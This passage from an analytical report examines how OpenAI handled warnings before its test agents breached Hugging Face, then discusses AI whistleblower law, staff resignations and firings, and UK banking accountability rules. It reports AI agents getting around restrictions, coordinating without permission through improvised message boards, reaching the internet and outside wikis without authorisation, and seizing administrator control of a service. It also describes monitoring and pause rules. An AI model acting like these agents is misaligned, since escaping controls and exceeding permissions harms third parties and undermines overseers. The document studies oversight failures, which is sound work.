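| Named response teams | Which security, safety and other teams must take part | Nobody owns the risk |
| Decision rights | Who can pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | The person who knows cannot stop the work |

The triggers would probably have made the most difference. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff saw in May and June. Under such a rule, an engineer who recognises the behaviour has to report it even if it seems harmless. Older instructions left more to judgement. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from January, already told managers to "promptly escalate issues", but a manager who considered the behaviour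 a curious experiment rather than an issue could follow that policy and still report nothing. OpenAI's governance framework for regulators, published on May 28, within days of the first warning, also has a section on detecting and sorting incidents.

Naming the security, safety and research teams in a response plan is useful, but the plan also needs one accountable person to lead the response. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August, the same month it promised clearer ownership.

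The technical report introduces the four measures with the words "Changes made" but describes most of them in the future tense. Some related changes were in force by August 26. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The software pages researchers and security engineers when it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

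This 30-minute rule may be more useful than all four planned measures. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show that the alarm was false, even if the warning was vague. The rule also gives the decision to the person who receives the page, which removes several handoffs. But it covers only the most severe alerts, and it is unclear whether the June 27 alert would have qualified. OpenAI was also still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

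In September, OpenAI introduced a process for publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks a case should be public, the employee can go to senior leadership.

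A process like this might have helped in late May, because it sends odd observations to people who study how models behave. But it is meant for deciding what to tell the public. It doesn't specify who can halt a run, and a deadline in business days is too slow for stopping a running agent.

The 35-second stop that OpenAI later described suggests it has built at least some of the shutdown tools it promised. The organisational measures are harder to check because, as of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the finished escalation protocol or named the people who hold the new decision rights.

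### How much staff could have known at the time

The table of dates makes the warnings look clearer than they were because it leaves out every other alert that OpenAI's staff handled that summer, most of which were presumably harmless. Letting a hacking test continue was a reasonable decision if the on-call team investigated 300 alerts in June and only one mattered, but a poor decision if the team investigated only three. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts the team investigated.

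In its technical report, the company says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its post from the same day, it says they "should have", and only that wording admits a mistake. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected and that there were also "things internally that we can change and improve".

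Some of these decisions are easier to excuse than others, because the problem was harder to recognise at the time. In June, few people had seen large numbers of agents organise themselves without permission, and the on-call staff had to judge an unfamiliar event while a test was running. The team needed no foresight in late May, because an agent that reaches the internet without permission has already broken a rule. The restart on July 7 is the hardest to defend, because responders had just found that something had taken administrator control of an internal service. Even without foreseeing an attack on another company, they could have asked what had done it and whether it would try again.

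OpenAI says its current monitoring software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so they should be good at spotting this one, while the next problem may look different. A page wouldn't have been enough by itself, since the June 27 alert did reach a person.

### Who controls the evidence

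Almost everything the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues note that the record of the incident rests on a few sources: OpenAI's report, METR's report, a Hugging Face post and a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. Only OpenAI could describe what its own employees saw and did. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

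According to Forlini's article on the Black Hat talk, which was based on another outlet's notes, OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July and then removed the agents' ability to post. But the technical report says the leaders of incident response didn't know about the message board at that time. Engineers may have known when the leaders didn't, or the article may have simplified the talk. The internal messages from that week would show which explanation is right.

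The record was also incomplete when OpenAI published its report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts on a little-used German software wiki, and that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

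OpenAI has some legitimate reasons not to name staff. An on-call engineer named in the report could face harassment for a decision that many people would have made. Staff who expect publicity may also be less honest in the next internal review. But the company could protect them by giving job roles and times instead of names, for example by stating that a security engineer told a research manager about the message board on a certain day. Readers could then tell much more easily whether the May team failed to pass on the warning or a manager failed to act on it.

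The outside inquiry was not set up to fill this gap. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the warning in late May and the response after July 19. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The inquiry also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies.

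OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. It admits that worry about a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

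METR's report is still strong evidence about the agents. METR had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than its researchers could read, so it relied heavily on AI to analyse them. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly about how the agents had behaved. Several said the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. They may have learned this only while investigating in July, so their account doesn't show that they knew about the boards in May.

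Nguyen and colleagues argue that an inquiry which starts with the models' behaviour risks building the company's defence. They want investigators to start with managers' decisions and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. They are right that people chose to restart the tests, and that calling the agents "rogue" distracts from who those people were. But an investigator also needs to understand the agents to judge what the managers overlooked. OpenAI's responders treated the July compromise largely as a conventional security problem, which was part of the reason they missed its significance. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the breach itself "primarily as a security issue".

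METR has since called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, in which investigators can run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder. That access would help explain what the agents did, but to trace a lost warning, investigators would also need the incident tickets, the on-call records and interviews with the people who received the alerts. Government investigators may get some of these first. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show whom the May team told and who approved the restart on July 7.

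## Whistleblowing: who speaks up and whom the law protects

Suppose the OpenAI team that saw agents breaking the rules in late May told a manager, and the manager did nothing. The team could have gone to a more senior manager, written to the board, called a government office, talked to a journalist, resigned or kept quiet. The law protects only some of these choices, and an employee who makes an unprotected one can lose their job and a lot of money.

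Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or a hidden danger to someone who may be able to stop it. News reports often confuse it with resigning in protest, which means refusing to take part any longer and may reveal nothing new to outsiders. Whistleblower laws mainly stop employers from punishing people for a disclosure, so they do little for someone who has already left and wants to publish an opinion.

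### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike could choose what his team studied but couldn't make the company provide that computing power. According to Lawfare, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it almost as soon as he and his co-head, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Leike had tried to change things from inside, and Fortune (2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". His resignation in protest also gave outsiders useful information, because they could compare the shortage of computing power with the company's promise.

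Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, came closer to whistleblowing. He had no authority over security, but in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models' weights and research secrets. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident. He said that human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

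OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive, but that the company also told him the memo was a major factor. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal, and outsiders can't settle the dispute. If he did get a warning for writing to directors, the warning is hard to defend, because part-time directors depend on staff to tell them what executives leave out.

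Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who described Microsoft's test in India, resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He studied where AI was heading and what the company should do about it, and he could advise but not decide. OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

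That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements of this kind, tolerate open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Companies have the most reason to resist this last request, because it would let employees decide when a secret should become public.

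### Resignations in 2026

Public resignations have since become fairly common. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, a decision readers could assess for themselves. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", which is too general for anyone to check.

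**Jacob Coxon** got much more attention when he resigned from Anthropic on September 7. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Someone in that job can see how quickly models are improving and can influence how they learn, but can't slow the company down. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff didn't understand the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but were racing anyway because they trusted their rivals even less.

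Coxon's main charge concerned the strategy of both companies, so his resignation was a protest. It is unclear how far he had pressed the matter internally. An ordinary complaints channel would have been little use, because a compliance officer can't stop a race between companies. Fortune (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment.

Two of his former colleagues responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. These posts were arguably better evidence than the resignation, because both men still worked there and had more to lose by exaggerating. They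 also suggest that senior researchers at Anthropic felt able to criticise the company's position in public in September.

**David Robinson** announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, which paraphrases the essay at length. He therefore saw the evidence on each model's dangers and safeguards, and probably had much influence over how the company described them. But the framework gives the release decision to the chief executive.

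Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that releasing products and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he had not met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

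Wallstreetcn's paraphrase describes a second failure after the Hugging Face breach. A monitor raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff took two and a half hours to end it by hand.

Robinson was unusually well placed to use internal routes because he had written some of the rules himself. He came to think that staff were too busy with the next launch to consider major changes and that pressure would have to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These steps address some of the failures he listed but not his point about the pace of launches. However, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which is some evidence that it didn't always put launches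 first.

### The three safety staff OpenAI fired

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

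Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three have described the reasons OpenAI gave them:

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and "Talking to METR was my job" |
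| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT didn't act on her request to remove it |

On October 8 the three fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the recipients as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its advanced models easy to monitor, let outside assessors work inside the company, and protect open discussion. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also denied having told The Information, a news site, about problems with monitoring Astra.

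OpenAI replied that each of the fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

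By their own account, these three weren't whistleblowers. They deny leaking anything, and Korbak says he was doing his job. Wang's case also makes it harder to explain all three firings as punishment for talking to METR. The three feared OpenAI would use the firings to cut METR off, but in November OpenAI let METR and three other organisations begin assessing its models from inside the company.

OpenAI has still explained too little for its remaining staff to know what to avoid. If Korbak sent METR a restricted document without permission, his colleagues can learn to ask first. If he was too frank in conversations he was supposed to have, they will learn to tell outside investigators less. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individuals, including their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but it could say what kind of act broke the rules without publishing the secret or naming who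 did what.

Before METR arrived, OpenAI could have written down who decides what investigators may see, and listed what Korbak could tell them without asking. That might have prevented the dispute, or at least made it easier to resolve, because the two sides would then be arguing about whether he had followed the list.

### The people who haven't spoken up

Almost everyone in these cases did research, policy or safety work. When Kokotajlo complained in August 2024 about how many safety researchers had left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) named another eight who had left. Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode before OpenAI fired her, worked on product policy. Sales staff and the engineers who run computing clusters rarely appear in the best-known cases, though they see things that researchers don't, such as which customer got an exception or which alarm somebody turned off.

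Salespeople and infrastructure engineers may speak out less often than safety researchers because they have less to report, or because managers fix what they report. Other explanations are also plausible. A salesperson's evidence usually consists of a customer's confidential plans, and the customer as well as the employer could sue if it were published. An infrastructure engineer who reveals a security flaw also reveals it to attackers. The salesperson might see the problem as a bad deal, and the engineer might see it as a bug, rather than as a danger to the public. Safety researchers have colleagues at other organisations who respect them for speaking out and may offer them a job afterwards. Journalists also look for them because a safety researcher's resignation makes a better headline than an account manager's.

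Nobody seems to have data on how much each explanation matters. The result is that the public hears a lot about whether superintelligence will kill everyone and much less about everyday failures that may be easier to fix. A joint letter may attract people who wouldn't speak alone. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter in July 2026 that called for tools to slow AI development. But a letter that many people can sign is unlikely to contain the details of one customer's contract.

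### Whom California's law protects

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added rules on whistleblowers in AI to the state's Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", which the law defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage
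- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or gets hurt
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee wins a case, a court can order the developer to pay their legal fees, according to CalMatters.

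The definition is easy to apply to some jobs and hard to apply to others:

| Role | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who tests models for hacking ability | Almost certainly | Assessing the risk is the whole job |
| Engineer on call for security alerts | Probably | The engineer addresses possible incidents, although one who only restarts crashed servers might not qualify |
| Product manager | Unclear | Choosing a launch's safeguards looks like managing risk, but choosing its price doesn't |
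| Salesperson | Probably not | The exception might be one whose duties include vetting customers for dangerous uses |
| Contractor | Probably not | The definition covers employees, although a court can decide that a "contractor" is legally an employee |

The last row probably excludes most of the roughly 50,000 people who chatted with Anthropic's models while the filters were off. It probably also excludes staff at Irregular, which built the test environments with the open internet connection, because they worked for a supplier rather than the developer.

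The definition also gives developers some influence over who is protected. In the RACI example, sales staff were responsible for vetting the security firm, so a salesperson could show a court the matrix and argue that she was managing the risk. She would have a much weaker case if the company had given vetting to the policy team. If managing a risk is nobody's job, the person who notices it may not be a covered employee.

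A broad definition of who is protected seems better than a narrow one. The law only protects reports to officials and people inside the company, so a mistaken salesperson would waste a few hours of an investigator's time, and hearing from a salesperson who is right seems worth that. The case for a narrow definition is that evaluators and security engineers can usually tell a real danger from a rumour, and a developer can give extra training to a small group.

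The threshold for danger is also high, since a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These rules would therefore probably not protect a reviewer who thinks that one ChatGPT user is planning a shooting, and Beiermeister's objections to erotic chat wouldn't have qualified either.

Even evaluators lose this protection if they report to someone who isn't on the law's list of recipients. Korbak and Balesni may well have been covered employees, but METR, a private organisation, isn't on the list. Nor is X, where Coxon published his warning, or The Atlantic.

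### Reports of lawbreaking

Defenders of the narrow definition can point out that California already protects other employees who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a law or regulation and tells the government or a superior. It doesn't limit protection to certain jobs or require a minimum number of deaths.

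SB 53 strengthens this reply because it requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A salesperson who learns that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report a suspected violation of state law. A product manager who knows that the company misled the public about a catastrophic risk could probably do the same.

The remaining gap is for dangers that break no law or promise, or that nobody recognises as illegal until later. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. If a court agrees, an engineer who had complained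 about that environment in June would have been reporting lawbreaking. But few engineers would have considered a message board for AI agents a public nuisance, and most would want to know whether they were protected before complaining.

Sayidali and colleagues use the same breach to argue for a federal law. They explain that private-sector workers in the United States are generally protected only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. It would cover reports made inside or outside the company, and developers couldn't force the resulting disputes into private arbitration.

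Its wording resembles California's, but it doesn't require 50 casualties or depend on an employee's duties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. In August it was still a proposal, and Sayidali and colleagues, who support it, wanted Congress to close three gaps.

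Congress could also weaken existing protection. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law's final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower rules survived.

The European Union protects whistleblowers only when they report a suspected breach of EU law, so reporting a danger isn't enough by itself. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure online channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and exchange messages with officials. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former employees, including many people whom California's law leaves out. But it would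 do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired her for using the channel.

### Internal channels

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The developer must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The summaries would make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint like Aschenbrenner's.

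The timetable is much too slow for a misbehaving agent. About six weeks passed between the first signs at OpenAI in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer who used the channel on the first day could have expected one monthly update before the attack, and the directors might not have read about the engineer's report until afterwards. The channel is better suited to slow problems, such as a testing team that never gets enough time.

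Developers' own policies differ mainly in what they cover and who receives a report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* applies to the whole company, and staff can also call an anonymous hotline. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's frontier safety policy was narrower and let staff anonymously report breaches of that policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer could go to the board instead. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and not to hide that such agreements exist.

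Anthropic's exception for the officer is valuable because it's awkward to take complaints about a safety policy to the person who runs it. OpenAI's broader policy is more useful for disputes like the one over adult mode, which may not violate any safety framework. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. Publishing the policy lets applicants read it before they take a job and lets lawyers look for loopholes, but it doesn't show whether the policy works. To show that, a company could publish how many reports it gets each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still work there two years later.

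### Secrets and warnings

Companies have serious reasons to punish leaks, which can't be undone. A leaked description of a security weakness can help a thief steal a model, and a leaked training method can help a careless competitor catch up. Leaks also make executives share less with their own staff, so fewer people know enough to notice the next problem.

But the company also decides what counts as confidential, and it can apply the label to facts that are merely embarrassing. The 2024 exit agreements went further and discouraged former staff from criticising OpenAI even when the criticism revealed no secrets.

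Much of the conflict between whistleblowing and security disappears if the employee can choose a suitable recipient. Aschenbrenner's memo was safe with the board, but it would have been dangerous in a newspaper because it was about how spies could steal the company's secrets. Revealing that a company broke a public promise, however, gives an attacker very little help. Most warnings can also leave out the dangerous details. For example, an engineer can report that a monitor misses a third of test runs without explaining how to evade it.

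The EU directive follows this approach. It generally protects people who go public only if they have already reported the problem to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public or good reason to think an official report would fail. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed something similar. An employee may still misjudge whether a response is adequate, or publish too soon out of impatience. But if the law never protects public disclosure, a company and a slow regulator can keep a danger secret indefinitely.

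Developers could reduce the pressure to go public by approving some outsiders in advance for employees to talk to. OpenAI, for example, could let any employee discuss safety with METR's embedded assessors without asking permission, provided that the assessors had signed confidentiality agreements and the employee didn't share model weights or customers' data. METR would sometimes hear trade secrets it didn't need, but an engineer worried by an alert could talk to an independent expert the same day, and the conversation would clearly be part of the job.

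## Whether naming a responsible person changes conduct

An employee with a warning needs to know which executive has to deal with it, but few AI developers have published this information. British banks have had to name the executives responsible since 2016, and their experience is the closest thing to a large test of whether naming a responsible person changes how people behave.

### How the British regime works

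The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which criticised the banks' three lines of defence, also found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the 2008 crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which started with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The regime is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

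The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which a bank's most senior decision-makers, such as the chief executive, the head of finance and the chair of the board's risk committee, need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a **statement of responsibilities** that lists what they answer for. Some duties come with the job. The head of operations, for example, answers for the bank's technology. The regulators also list other responsibilities, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, and the bank must assign each one to a senior manager. The prescribed list fixes a weakness of the RACI matrix, which can look complete even when it leaves out a task nobody thought of. The bank also draws up a **responsibilities map** that shows how its management and governance fit together.

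Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business. They can delegate work, but must also take reasonable steps to oversee it. A bad result alone doesn't mean a manager has broken the rule.

The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious damage. The bank itself checks every year that they are fit for their jobs. A bank that hires a senior manager or certified employee must get references covering the previous six years. Separate pay rules let banks withhold or reclaim bonuses.

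### What the banks told their regulator

For its evaluation, the PRA examined its own data, interviewed practitioners and sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers in early 2020. It got 120 replies.

| Reported effect of the regime | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour across the industry | Senior managers | 94% |
| Better behaviour across the industry | Governance staff | 96% |
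| Better working practices for themselves and close colleagues | Senior managers | 83% |
| Better handovers between staff | Governance staff | 94% |
| Better whistleblowing procedures | Governance staff | 47% |
| More risk aversion across the industry | Governance staff | About half |

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions concerned. That seems a minor problem, since the PRA chose a cross-section of firms and most of them replied. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. One part of the survey went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and the other to the department that implemented it, so the PRA was asking people whether their own work had succeeded. The PRA also supervises their employers, and it advises caution about the results for that reason. More of the senior managers reported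 improvement in the industry (94%) than in their own practices and those of close colleagues (83%).

The survey has no comparison group either. Banks were adjusting to other reforms at the time, including the pay rules, so better behaviour might have had another cause. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA couldn't show that the regime had added to these cuts.

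Bank employees had less reason to overstate the regime's benefits. The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked them whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is probably the best evidence in the evaluation, though the survey expanded to a wider group over those years and the first figure dates from the year the regime began.

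Reports like these are fairly good evidence that firms changed their procedures. A bank's governance department should know whether departing managers now leave proper handover notes, but it is much less able to judge whether the bank takes fewer foolish risks. The survey didn't measure losses or harm to customers. In *SMCR*, the trade body UK Finance also surveyed its members and found that senior managers clearly understood how they could be held accountable. But some respondents complained that the regime had made people focus on recording decisions instead of the wider culture.

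Most firms that only the FCA regulates joined the regime in December 2019, almost four years after the banks. Researchers may be able to run a better test by comparing misconduct in the two groups before and after each start date, although asset managers and banks differ in many other ways.

### How often regulators punish anyone

Regulators have punished very few senior managers. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017 but issued final notices to only two people.

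The first concerned Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. Regulators fined him £642,430 (Brearley, *Barclays boss fined more than £640,000 in whistleblowing case*). The fine may have warned other executives against hunting for whistleblowers, but it was clear who was at fault without a responsibilities map.

Carlos Abarca's case at TSB is closer to what the regime was designed for. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* says the PRA fined him for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank properly supervised an outsourced IT project. The PRA later fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, about £119,000 over poor record-keeping and breaches of limits on large exposures. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing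 to take "reasonable steps"* counts his case as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

In 2020 there were about 7,850 senior management posts under the PRA alone, so a manager's chance of a fine is very small. The small number of fines could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators rarely enforce it. Banks also notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers only 16 times in about four and a half years, a number the PRA called "modest".

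The regime may have more effect through ordinary supervision. When the PRA sets a priority, it asks which senior manager has to deliver it and what will happen if that person fails. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% of its supervisors thought the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors have their own reasons to approve of the regime, but having a name plausibly helps them, because one person then has to answer a letter that could otherwise be passed around several departments.

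### What Britain is cutting

The UK government now thinks parts of the regime are not worth the burden they place on firms. Its April 2026 consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), sets out plans to take the certification rules and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities out of legislation and let regulators write lighter ones. The government also wants fewer appointments to need approval in advance. It aims to halve the regime's burden on firms.

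On October 22, UK regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). It also admits that the proposals could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. Firms would only have to notify the regulator of appointments to some senior posts, a change that lawyers warn about in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The consultation closes in January 2027.

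Britain is keeping named senior managers and their duty to take reasonable steps. Firms told the government that annual certificates had become a formality. This is plausible, but most of the 58 responses came from firms that bear the costs or from their trade associations. A minority warned that too few senior roles could leave gaps or overburden the people who remained. An AI developer that wanted to copy the regime could reasonably start by naming a dozen executives, without certifying thousands of staff.

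### What AI staff say about responsibility

The PRA's survey mostly reached senior people or those in governance departments. Researchers who interviewed more junior staff at companies that build AI got less encouraging answers.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners. They found that companies commonly acted only under outside pressure, for example from the media or regulators, and that work on fairness went undone because people were unsure whose job it was. Naming a responsible person would help with the second problem.

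Naming a responsible executive would help less where engineers leave possible harms to other people, because it doesn't settle which of those harms each engineer should look for. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. Many thought the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility. Engineers build AI systems from parts that other people have made, and those interviewed often left possible harms to whoever had handled the software before them or would handle it next.

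Other staff had specific concerns but could do little about them. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, but company incentives and insecure personal circumstances limited how they could act. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees were responsible for ethics but often lacked the decision rights to go with it. Their companies put product launches ahead of ethics work, which was hard to capture in the metrics the companies used for success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these employees relied on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

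Together the four studies include about 100 interviews, enough to understand how responsibility gets lost but not how often, particularly if people with complaints were more willing to take part. None of the studies compares a company before and after it named a responsible person. Their fieldwork also predates almost all frontier safety policies, and they deal more with matters such as fairness, privacy and military use than with catastrophic risk. Some of the problems have lasted, though. Product managers interviewed in 2025 for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* were still assuming that other teams had dealt with safety.

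### Scapegoats

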